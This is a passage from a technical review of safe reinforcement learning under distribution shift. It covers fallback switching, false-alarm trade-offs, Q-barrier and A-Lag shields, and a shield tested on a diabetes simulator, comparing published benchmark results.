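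At each step, a learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent takes it only if the mentor chose the same action in a sufficiently similar earlier state, and asks otherwise, apart from some extra queries at random. After $T$ steps, the agent's expected shortfall relative to the mentor and its number of queries both grow roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the state. Both therefore become negligible per step in the long run, but the run may have to be very long. Ignoring constants, an agent with a million steps asks on about 3% of them if $n = 1$ and on about 53% if $n = 10$.

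The proof assumes that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in similar states, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. On the icy road, the assumption fails if the state contains speed and distance but not grip, because advice from a dry road then seems to apply. The agent in this theory is not meta-trained and begins without recordings.

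Guarantees without a mentor need other strong assumptions. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), some require a known safe policy, periodic resets and observable costs. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learns to avoid irreversible states and asks for human help if it enters one anyway, for example after a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. This reduces the need for constant supervision during training, but the agent asks for help after the harm has occurred.

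### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1 deployment in 100 involves an OOD task, and the detector catches 95% of these but raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar tasks. Over 10,000 deployments, it raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of alarms are correct.

Switching may still be worthwhile. Let $H$ be the net benefit of switching on an OOD task and $R$ the return lost by switching on a familiar one, both on the same scale. If $p$ is the share of OOD tasks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, switching pays on average when

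$$p\,d\,H > (1-p)\,f\,R, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{H}{R} > \frac{(1-p)f}{p\,d}.$$

| OOD tasks | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real | Switching pays if $H/R$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 16% | 5.2 |
| 1% | 1% | 49% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 5% | 68% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 53 |

A delivery robot that parks after a false alarm loses one delivery, so preventing a serious injury easily justifies the switch even if most alarms are false. False alarms are a bigger problem for an insulin controller, because switching to a conservative policy during a familiar task can harm the patient. Late alarms also reduce the benefit of switching. If half of the avoidable harm occurs before the alarm, $H$ halves, so in the first row the full harm must be more than 10.4 times $R$ to justify the switch.

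This calculation lets higher return offset harm, which a fixed cost budget does not allow. Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent incurs an average cost of 4 on familiar tasks and 200 on OOD tasks, while the fallback incurs 1 on either. Without switching, the average over all deployments is 5.96, which is over budget. If the detector from the first row triggers the switch before any cost occurs, the average falls to 3.92, which is within budget. However, the average on the OOD tasks, for which the fallback was added, is still 10.95, mostly because the detector misses 5% of them.

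### Handing control back

A permanent switch limits harm on a real OOD task, but after a false alarm the agent loses the use of its original policy for the rest of the deployment. A temporary switch reduces that loss but can repeat the harm if the task really is OOD. On the icy road, the detector designed for this specific change allowed an average of 1.4 collisions before its alarm. If the car returns to its original policy three times and the detector restarts each time, the expected total rises to 5.6 collisions.

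*SEVI* (2026), a method for physical robots, returns control to the task policy as soon as that policy proposes actions with low estimated risk and low uncertainty. Such a rule can trap a robot in a loop where the task policy heads for a hazard, the recovery policy steers away, and the task policy heads back. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) addresses a related problem by choosing between a base policy and a fallback at each step. Under the stated assumptions, the combination can reach the goal if the fallback can, but this guarantee does not limit the cost along the way.

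Graded switching uses the fallback more as the evidence of danger grows. If the agent's policy costs 12 per episode and the fallback costs 1, choosing the fallback at random in 64% of episodes keeps the expected cost just within a budget of 5, but the other 36% still cost 12 each. Averaging the two policies' actions instead can be dangerous, because if one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average drives into it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) relaxes SPIBB's strict rule for copying the baseline and reports better safety and average performance than SPIBB.

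Whether control can return safely depends on what data the fallback policy collects. A parked car takes no brake readings, so a detector that adds up evidence from the brakes stays at its alarm level even if the alarm was false. A car that continues at 2 m/s can keep testing its brakes and needs only 1 m to stop on ice. On the 6 m/s² road, each reading lowers the cumulative sum by 0.5 on average, so a false alarm clears after about 14 readings. On ice, the sum keeps rising and the car stays slow.

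Training can also teach an agent to fall back every time. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) includes an experiment with a small maze-solving network that could go to either the goal or a safe square. When the safe square gave a reward of 0.4, the network went there in every episode after a few updates and stopped solving the maze. A reward of 0.1 drove use of the safe square toward zero. A useful policy could emerge when the reward for the safe square was lower than the network's success rate at the maze. While the network is still weak, a high fallback reward exceeds the average reward from attempting the maze, so the network stops attempting it and gets no practice.

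### Fallback in safe meta-reinforcement learning

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a safe meta-reinforcement learning agent can both detect an unfamiliar task and switch to a fallback from the first step. Luo and colleagues come closest, although they meta-train only the safety critic, not the recovery policy. Their method led to fewer violations on the damaged HalfCheetah and Ant than plain Recovery RL, which used only the recordings from the test environment, so the critic's experience of other environments helped. But their agent switches to the recovery policy based on predicted risk, with no separate check for unfamiliar tasks, and the recordings already contain thousands of violations on the new task.

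A full test would have to mix familiar and unfamiliar tasks, count all costs (including those before the alarm), and examine how the handover affects adaptation. Danesh and colleagues point out that an expert's presence is a distribution shift for an agent that trained alone. The expert's actions would also become part of an in-context agent's context, and the agent might draw wrong conclusions about the task from them.

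Recovery RL's training method could make this worse. When the recovery policy intervenes, the method records the resulting state as the outcome of the action the task policy proposed, which helps the task policy learn what its proposals lead to. If an in-context agent's history were labeled the same way, it might show that pressing the accelerator slows the car.

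## Checking actions against predicted or observed cost

Some corrections are lighter than switching to a fallback policy, because they leave the agent in control and change only how likely it is to take each action. A shield does this before harm occurs, by blocking actions with high predicted cost or making them less likely. A penalty based on observed cost acts later, because it rises only after an episode has gone over budget. Neither correction requires detecting that a task is unfamiliar, but both rely on networks trained on familiar tasks.

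### Comparing predicted cost with the remaining budget

The latent Q-barrier shield of Kwon and colleagues builds on SCARED, the in-context agent that did best on the shifted dark-room maps. A network compresses the current state and the history of the task into a vector $Z_t$, the latent state. Four cost critics then predict how much cost the rest of the episode will bring if the agent takes action $a$. The shield uses the highest of the four predictions, $\hat{Q}(Z_t, a)$. It subtracts this from the remaining budget $B_t$ to get the action's margin. A negative margin means that the action looks unaffordable, and the shield then reduces its probability:

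$$\pi_{\text{shield}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{-\max(0,\ \hat{Q}(Z_t,a) - B_t)}.$$

For robots, which have infinitely many possible actions, the shield samples eight actions from the agent's policy and uses the exponential factor to choose among them. All network parameters stay fixed on the new task, so the predictions change only because the history grows.

Suppose an agent prefers a shortcut to a detour, and its critics expect the following costs.

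| Action | Predicted cost | Agent alone | Shielded, 6 units left | Shielded, 2 units left | Shielded, none left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 5 | 60% | 60% | 7% | 2% |
| Detour | 1.5 | 30% | 30% | 70% | 39% |
| Wait | 0 | 10% | 10% | 23% | 58% |

With 6 units left, every action fits within the budget, so the shield changes nothing, whereas a plain cost penalty would still discourage the shortcut. With no budget left, the shielded agent still picks an action with a positive predicted cost about 41% of the time, so the shield discourages exceeding the budget but does not prevent it. Kwon and colleagues also tested a hard version that excludes actions that would exceed the budget whenever at least one action fits within it, and its results were similar in most environments.

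The deployed shield is more permissive than the formula because it multiplies the remaining budget before the comparison, by 1.25 in the dark room and velocity tasks and by 1.5 in the Point and Car navigation tasks. A Car robot with 20 units of budget left can therefore choose an action with a predicted cost of 30 without penalty.

### The one-step bound and its two errors

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on how much margin the agent can lose in one step:

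$$B_{t+1} - \min_{a'} \hat{Q}(Z_{t+1}, a') \;\ge\; B_t - \hat{Q}(Z_t, A_t) - \Delta_t - L\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the best margin available at the next step, and the first two terms on the right are the margin of the chosen action. The first error, $\Delta_t$, measures whether the critic's successive predictions fit together:

$$\Delta_t = \max\Big(0,\ C_{t+1} + \min_{a'} \hat{Q}(\hat{Z}_{t+1}, a') - \hat{Q}(Z_t, A_t)\Big).$$

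Here $\hat{Z}_{t+1}$ is the next latent state predicted by a learned dynamics model. The second error term, $L\varepsilon$, accounts for that model's inaccuracy. The actual latent state is at most $\varepsilon$ from the predicted one, and $L$ limits how quickly the critic's output changes with the latent state.

For example, suppose an agent with 5 units of cost budget left takes an action with a predicted cost of 3, so its margin is 2. The step costs 1, and the critic now predicts at least 3.5 more, so the new margin is $4 - 3.5 = 0.5$. The original prediction should have been at least $1 + 3.5 = 4.5$. With a perfect dynamics model, $\Delta_t$ is therefore 1.5, which equals the margin lost.

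If the best margin at the start is not negative, an episode exceeds its budget by at most the sum, over all steps, of the two errors and the selection gap. The selection gap is the difference between the chosen action's predicted cost and the lowest predicted cost. It can be positive even with perfect predictions, because the soft shield does not always choose the action with the lowest cost. If the errors and the gap total 0.2 per step, a 30-step episode can exceed its budget by up to 6 units.

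The bound requires no assumption about where the task comes from, so it also holds on out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks. But it does not limit the errors, which may be large on these tasks. On the icy road, for example, a critic trained on the two familiar roads predicts no collision if the car drives on for a moment. Until the car brakes, its observations match that prediction, so both errors can stay at zero even after the car has passed the last point where it could brake safely.

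In the shifted dark room, the critic may identify the type of danger but underestimate how common it is. A critic that still used the training frequency would predict about 1.6 collisions from entering ten new outer cells, while the average on shifted maps would be about 4.3 if obstacles were placed independently.

Kwon and colleagues measured related errors on the test tasks. The critic's predictions passed a discounted version of the consistency check on 72% of steps in the dark room, 71% in HalfCheetah and about 90% in the other three environments. The most pessimistic of the four critics' predictions, the highest, passed more often than their average in three environments but less often in Point and HalfCheetah. It is unclear how much of the error came from the distribution shift without the same measurements on training tasks.

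### Results on five benchmarks

Kwon and colleagues compared the shielded agent with plain SCARED on 100 test tasks per environment. Only the dark room, Point and Car tests use shifted maps, while the HalfCheetah and Ant tasks are unseen but in-distribution.

| Environment | Return with the shield | Mean cost, SCARED | Mean cost, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | From 0.62 to 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
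| Point | Up 36% | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| Car | Up 10% | 2.95 | 2.37 |
| Ant | From 248 to 324 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | From 253 to 154 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

The costs for Point and Car, two of the three shifted environments, leave out the first episode or two. In those episodes, the shielded agent had the least experience of the task and had higher costs than SCARED. In a separate test that varied the budget and counted all episodes, the shield lowered the average cost by only 2% in Point and 1% in Car. The table's returns for both environments come from this test.

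In the budget test, average cost exceeded the budget only when the budget was close to zero. The shielded agent also earned more than SCARED with small budgets. With a budget near 1 in the dark room, its total return over 50 episodes was above 40, while SCARED's stayed below 10. These are averages, and the study doesn't report a violation rate or excess cost.

The action check explains only part of the improvement, because the shielded agent was also trained to predict the next latent state, reward and cost, which improves the representation its policy uses. An experiment in the dark room separated the two effects.

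| Agent | Return | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | 0.63 | 1.66 |
| Extra training, no action check | 0.81 | 2.00 |
| Action check, no extra training | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Extra training alone produced two thirds of the full improvement in return but increased the cost. Adding the action check cut the cost by more than half. With the check alone, the cost was slightly higher than SCARED's, presumably because the critic was less accurate without the extra training.

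The check rejected far fewer actions in three of the robot tasks. With budget remaining, a single action sampled from the agent's policy passed 99.9% of the time in Point, 99.5% in Car and 97% in Ant. If all eight sampled actions pass, the shield picks one at random, which is the same as following the agent's policy. Budgets in Point and Car ranged from 10 to 50, far above the mean costs of 2 to 4. Most of the gains on these robots therefore probably came from the extra training, although a few corrections at critical moments could also matter.

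In HalfCheetah, return fell by 39% and cost by 81%. Kwon and colleagues point to its latent prediction error, which was the largest among the five environments. But this error changed the critic's prediction less than in the other four, at least in the critics' own units, which may differ between environments. A more direct clue is that in about 21% of decisions, none of the eight sampled actions passed the check, compared with 3% in Ant under the same range of budgets. HalfCheetah's critics thus seem to have overestimated cost.

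This is fairly good evidence of excessive caution. SCARED had the same inputs and earned 64% more, at a mean cost of 1.84 against an average budget of 2.5. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that SCARED also met the smallest budgets, but the averages do not show this. The task was in-distribution, so this failure can occur even on familiar tasks.

The agents also performed worse in long deployments. Kwon and colleagues trained the Point and Car agents with a context of 1,500 steps, or about 20 episodes, then ran them for 100 episodes with a moving window of the same length. In Point, the return fell from 0.64 in episode 20 to 0.34 in episode 100, and the cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5. In Car, the return fell from 0.91 to 0.04 by episode 50, while the cost fell from 1.4 to 0.2. Judged by cost alone, the Car agent would appear to have become safer. The tasks did not change during these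 runs, so an in-context agent can get worse over a long deployment without any further shift in the task.

### A new teacher for Safe Algorithm Distillation

A-Lag corrects an agent that learned by Safe Algorithm Distillation (Safe AD), so A-Lag's results depend on the recordings the agent imitated. Kwon and colleagues replaced the original PPO-Lagrangian recordings with recordings of a hand-designed teacher, which first searches for the hidden task and then exploits what it found.

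In the dark room, the teacher never repeats a move that caused a collision. After reaching the goal once, it takes the shortest known collision-free path. In the velocity tasks, it increases its speed every 25 steps until it first incurs a cost, then returns to the last cost-free speed. It later narrows the gap between the two speeds if the budget allows. Each agent learned from a strong version of the teacher and a weaker one that earned about half as much reward after its discovery.

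If every recorded episode starts with the maximum budget, a small remaining budget appears only after the teacher has already incurred costs, so the recordings never show a cautious start. Kwon and colleagues therefore also drew a random budget for each recording. In the dark room, this raised Safe AD's final return by 0.17, lowered its mean cost by about 0.8 and reduced its violation rate by 8.5 percentage points. Return also rose in the other environments, but so did cost in Point, Car and Ant. Part of the benefit may come from matching the training budgets to the test budgets, which were also random.

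The new Safe AD did far better than the original in HalfCheetah, Ant and Car. This comparison does not isolate the teacher's effect, because the original learned from only eight tasks per environment, used older settings and was tested under a different protocol. In the dark room, the new agent learned from 309 tasks.

Safe AD also imitated its teacher imperfectly. On its training tasks, the teacher exceeded the budget in about 5% of dark-room episodes and between 7% and 13% of Ant episodes. Safe AD exceeded it in 23% of dark-room test episodes and 36% of Ant test episodes. The Ant test tasks were in-distribution, so a student can be much less safe than its teacher even without an OOD task.

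### Raising a penalty after a violation

A-Lag adds a small network that predicts the immediate cost $\hat{c}(a)$ of each action. It then changes the agent's action probabilities to

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{-\lambda\, \hat{c}(a)}.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ rises after an episode over budget and falls after one under budget. It starts at zero on each new task, so the first episode has no protection beyond what the agent learned in training.

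Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, raising the penalty never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat{c}] = -\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat{c}) \le 0.$$

The formula also shows that if the network predicts the same cost for every action, the variance is zero and no value of $\lambda$ changes the agent's behaviour. The result does not cover actual episode cost, because an action with a low cost now can lead to a high-cost state later.

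The two agents compare as follows on test tasks, with Safe AD's figure first and A-Lag's second.

| Environment | Final return | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0.894 / 0.832 | 3.85 / 3.45 | 22.9% / 18.0% | 0.60 / 0.39 |
| Point | 0.173 / 0.164 | 10.04 / 9.69 | 13.9% / 13.7% | 4.20 / 3.88 |
| Car | 0.489 / 0.461 | 14.77 / 11.80 | 20.7% / 16.4% | 5.84 / 3.99 |
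| HalfCheetah | 207 / 219 | 3.70 / 3.59 | 12.3% / 15.8% | 2.46 / 1.99 |
| Ant | 351 / 286 | 5.55 / 4.08 | 35.6% / 18.4% | 2.17 / 2.23 |

A-Lag did not have both a lower violation rate and a higher return in any environment. In Car, budgets averaged 30 and A-Lag's mean cost was 11.8, yet one episode in six went over budget.

Some of these differences come from chance variation between training runs. With the penalty held at zero, A-Lag follows a policy trained with the same objective as Safe AD, but the two networks still behave differently. In Ant, A-Lag had a violation rate of 21.0% without the penalty, so the penalty accounts for only 2.6 of the 17.2 percentage points between A-Lag and Safe AD. The penalty also raised Ant's mean cost from 3.54 to 4.08 and its excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. In HalfCheetah, the penalty reduced the violation rate from 18.2% to 15.8%, so it does not explain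 A-Lag's higher rate there.

Measured this way, the penalty lowered the violation rate by 2 to 4 percentage points in four environments and by 0.2 in Point, a modest but fairly consistent effect. A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD in mean cost is less robust. When Kwon and colleagues varied the share of recordings from the stronger teacher, A-Lag had the lower mean cost in 16 of 25 comparisons. In Ant, with recordings from the weaker teacher only, its mean cost was 18.95, compared with 6.15 for Safe AD.

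In the same study, the Constrained Decision Transformer had the lowest dark-room violation rate of the three agents, 10.8%, with a final return of 0.010. Failure to learn the search explains this result better than caution does. The agent's mean cost of 2.14 shows that it moved about and collided with obstacles, and in Ant its mean cost was 43 and its excess cost about 40. Kwon and colleagues did not tune the transformer's settings separately and supplied its return target and budget differently from the original design, so these results may understate what the method can do.

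### Predicting the dynamics of an unfamiliar system

Other shields predict what will happen next and check whether it is dangerous. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks that differ in properties the agent cannot observe, such as friction or gravity. Training steers the policy away from high-cost regions. During deployment, a function encoder infers the dynamics from recent transitions, and the shield uses the inferred dynamics to forecast the risk of each action.

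A function encoder represents a system as a weighted sum of learned basis functions,

$$f(s,a) \approx \sum_k w_k\, g_k(s,a),$$

and finds the weights $w_k$ from data on the new task. This can reach beyond the training range in a way that a belief over known tasks cannot. Suppose the two basis functions are the training roads, with decelerations of 8 and 6 m/s². A belief has weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so its average always lies between 6 and 8. A function encoder can use weights of −2 and 3, which give $-16 + 18 = 2$, the deceleration on ice. With the noisy brake sensor, it would still need several readings for a useful estimate. And if the brakes of a new car faded as they heated up, no weighted sum of the two roads could describe them.

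The shield adds a safety margin based on conformal prediction. A margin calibrated on familiar dynamics may be too small for unfamiliar ones. A margin that adapts during deployment can widen, but only after larger errors have occurred.

Kwon and colleagues prove a link between the shield's prediction errors and bounds on the average cost rate, the cost per step over a long run. This rate can be low even if the agent violates constraints early on. In simulated benchmarks with varying hidden parameters, they report that their method balances return and safety better than the baselines and generalises reliably to unseen dynamics, with modestly more computation.

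### Unseen patients in a diabetes simulator

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests a similar shield on simulated diabetes patients. The agent recommends meals and insulin doses without seeing the patient's insulin sensitivity or absorption rate. The paper covers eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, three treatment settings and three age groups. None of the agents was meta-trained. Each learned from a single patient in one setting and age group and was then tested for seven simulated days on patients it had never seen.

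The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that blood sugar stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The table gives each algorithm's time in range without a shield, then how many percentage points the shield added on unseen patients.

| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
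| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points on unseen patients, or about two and a half hours a day on average, and an index of clinical risk rose for the same seven. The eighth, PCPO, did not get worse, but it had controlled even its training patient badly. This is clear evidence that constrained training does not by itself carry over to new dynamics. Training on one patient is an especially severe test, however, because it does not reward the agent for learning how patients differ, whereas a meta-trained agent would train on many patients.

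The shield predicts blood sugar up to two hours ahead by combining several basic patterns of glucose change, with weights fitted to the patient's recent data, much as a function encoder does. It makes a prediction for each of the agent's most likely insulin doses combined with each possible meal. If the predicted minimum falls below 80 mg/dL, or the maximum exceeds an upper threshold, the shield makes that action less likely. A separate rule, which needs no predictions, gives carbohydrates and blocks insulin when the current value is below 60. The predictive check is off between 60 and 80 because small errors there caused repeated unnecessary corrections, so it does not cover values between 60 and 70, which are already below the clinical limit.

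The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 above the limit of 70. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the model overestimates blood sugar by more than this margin with probability at most $\alpha$, then an action that passes the check keeps blood sugar at or above 70 over the prediction horizon with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee is weaker over a long deployment because it applies to each decision separately. With a decision every five minutes, seven days contain 2,016 decisions, and an $\alpha$ of 1% allows blood sugar to fall below 70 after about 20 of them. The shield can also choose actions that fail the check, because it lowers their probability without ruling them out.

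The model's average error was 2.8 mg/dL, well below the margin. But whether the guarantee holds depends on rare large overestimates, which are most likely for a patient who responds unlike any patient in the training data. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

With PCPO excluded, the shield restored about 6 percentage points on average, compared with a loss of about 10. The comparison is rough because the results by treatment imply slightly different unshielded averages. The gains of 13 to 14 points that the abstract highlights for PPO-Lag and CPO occurred only in type 2 diabetes with a pump. Without a pump, the shield made blood sugar more variable for three algorithms, including PPO-Lag.

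A shield that chooses among an agent's own proposals needs at least one good proposal, which probably explains why PCPO gained little. Fixed rules sometimes worked better with such weak agents. With most other agents, the rules did worse than the predictive shield and often worse than no shield. They gave too much insulin for high blood sugar, then a meal for the resulting low, and the cycle repeated.

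### What each correction needs

The diabetes shield has an advantage over a shield in the dark room because the glucose limits of 70 and 180 mg/dL are the same for every patient, so its model only has to learn how the patient responds. In the dark room, the dynamics stay the same but the obstacles are hidden, so a shield could not locate them even with a perfect model of movement.

| Correction | What it needs | When it fails |
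|---|---|---|
| Q-barrier shield | An accurate prediction of cost for the rest of the episode | The critics misjudge an unfamiliar danger |
| Adaptive Shielding and the diabetes shield | An accurate dynamics model and a valid test for dangerous outcomes | The model cannot represent the new dynamics, or the definition of danger changes |
| A-Lag | An episode already over budget and a prediction of which actions cost less | The first violation is unacceptable, or all actions have the same predicted cost |

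The walking robot whose speed limit drops after training would test all three. A model that predicts the robot's movements perfectly can still allow a speed above the new limit. The Q-barrier critics may predict no cost until the first cost signals enter the history. A-Lag responds after the first episode over budget, but its penalty slows the robot only if the cost network has learned that faster movement tends to produce higher cost.

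The corrections could complement one another. For instance, a predictive shield could become stricter after an observed overrun, making it less dependent on the accuracy of its first predictions. In their work on the Q-barrier, Kwon and colleagues suggest adapting the shield's strength to uncertainty and the remaining budget.

Minjae Kwon and Lu Feng co-wrote all four studies, as well as the paper that introduced SCARED and its benchmarks. The Q-barrier and A-Lag studies both use versions of those benchmarks, but their grids, budgets and measures differ. Kwon and colleagues left SCARED and the Q-barrier shield out of the A-Lag comparison because both learn by interacting with the training environments, while A-Lag learns from recordings. The published results therefore cannot be used to rank the methods. Agreement between these studies is also weaker evidence than agreement between separate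 groups would be, because the studies may share design choices and code. An independent test could start from the published Q-barrier code, run it on another group's shifted tasks, and report violation rate and excess cost from the first episode.
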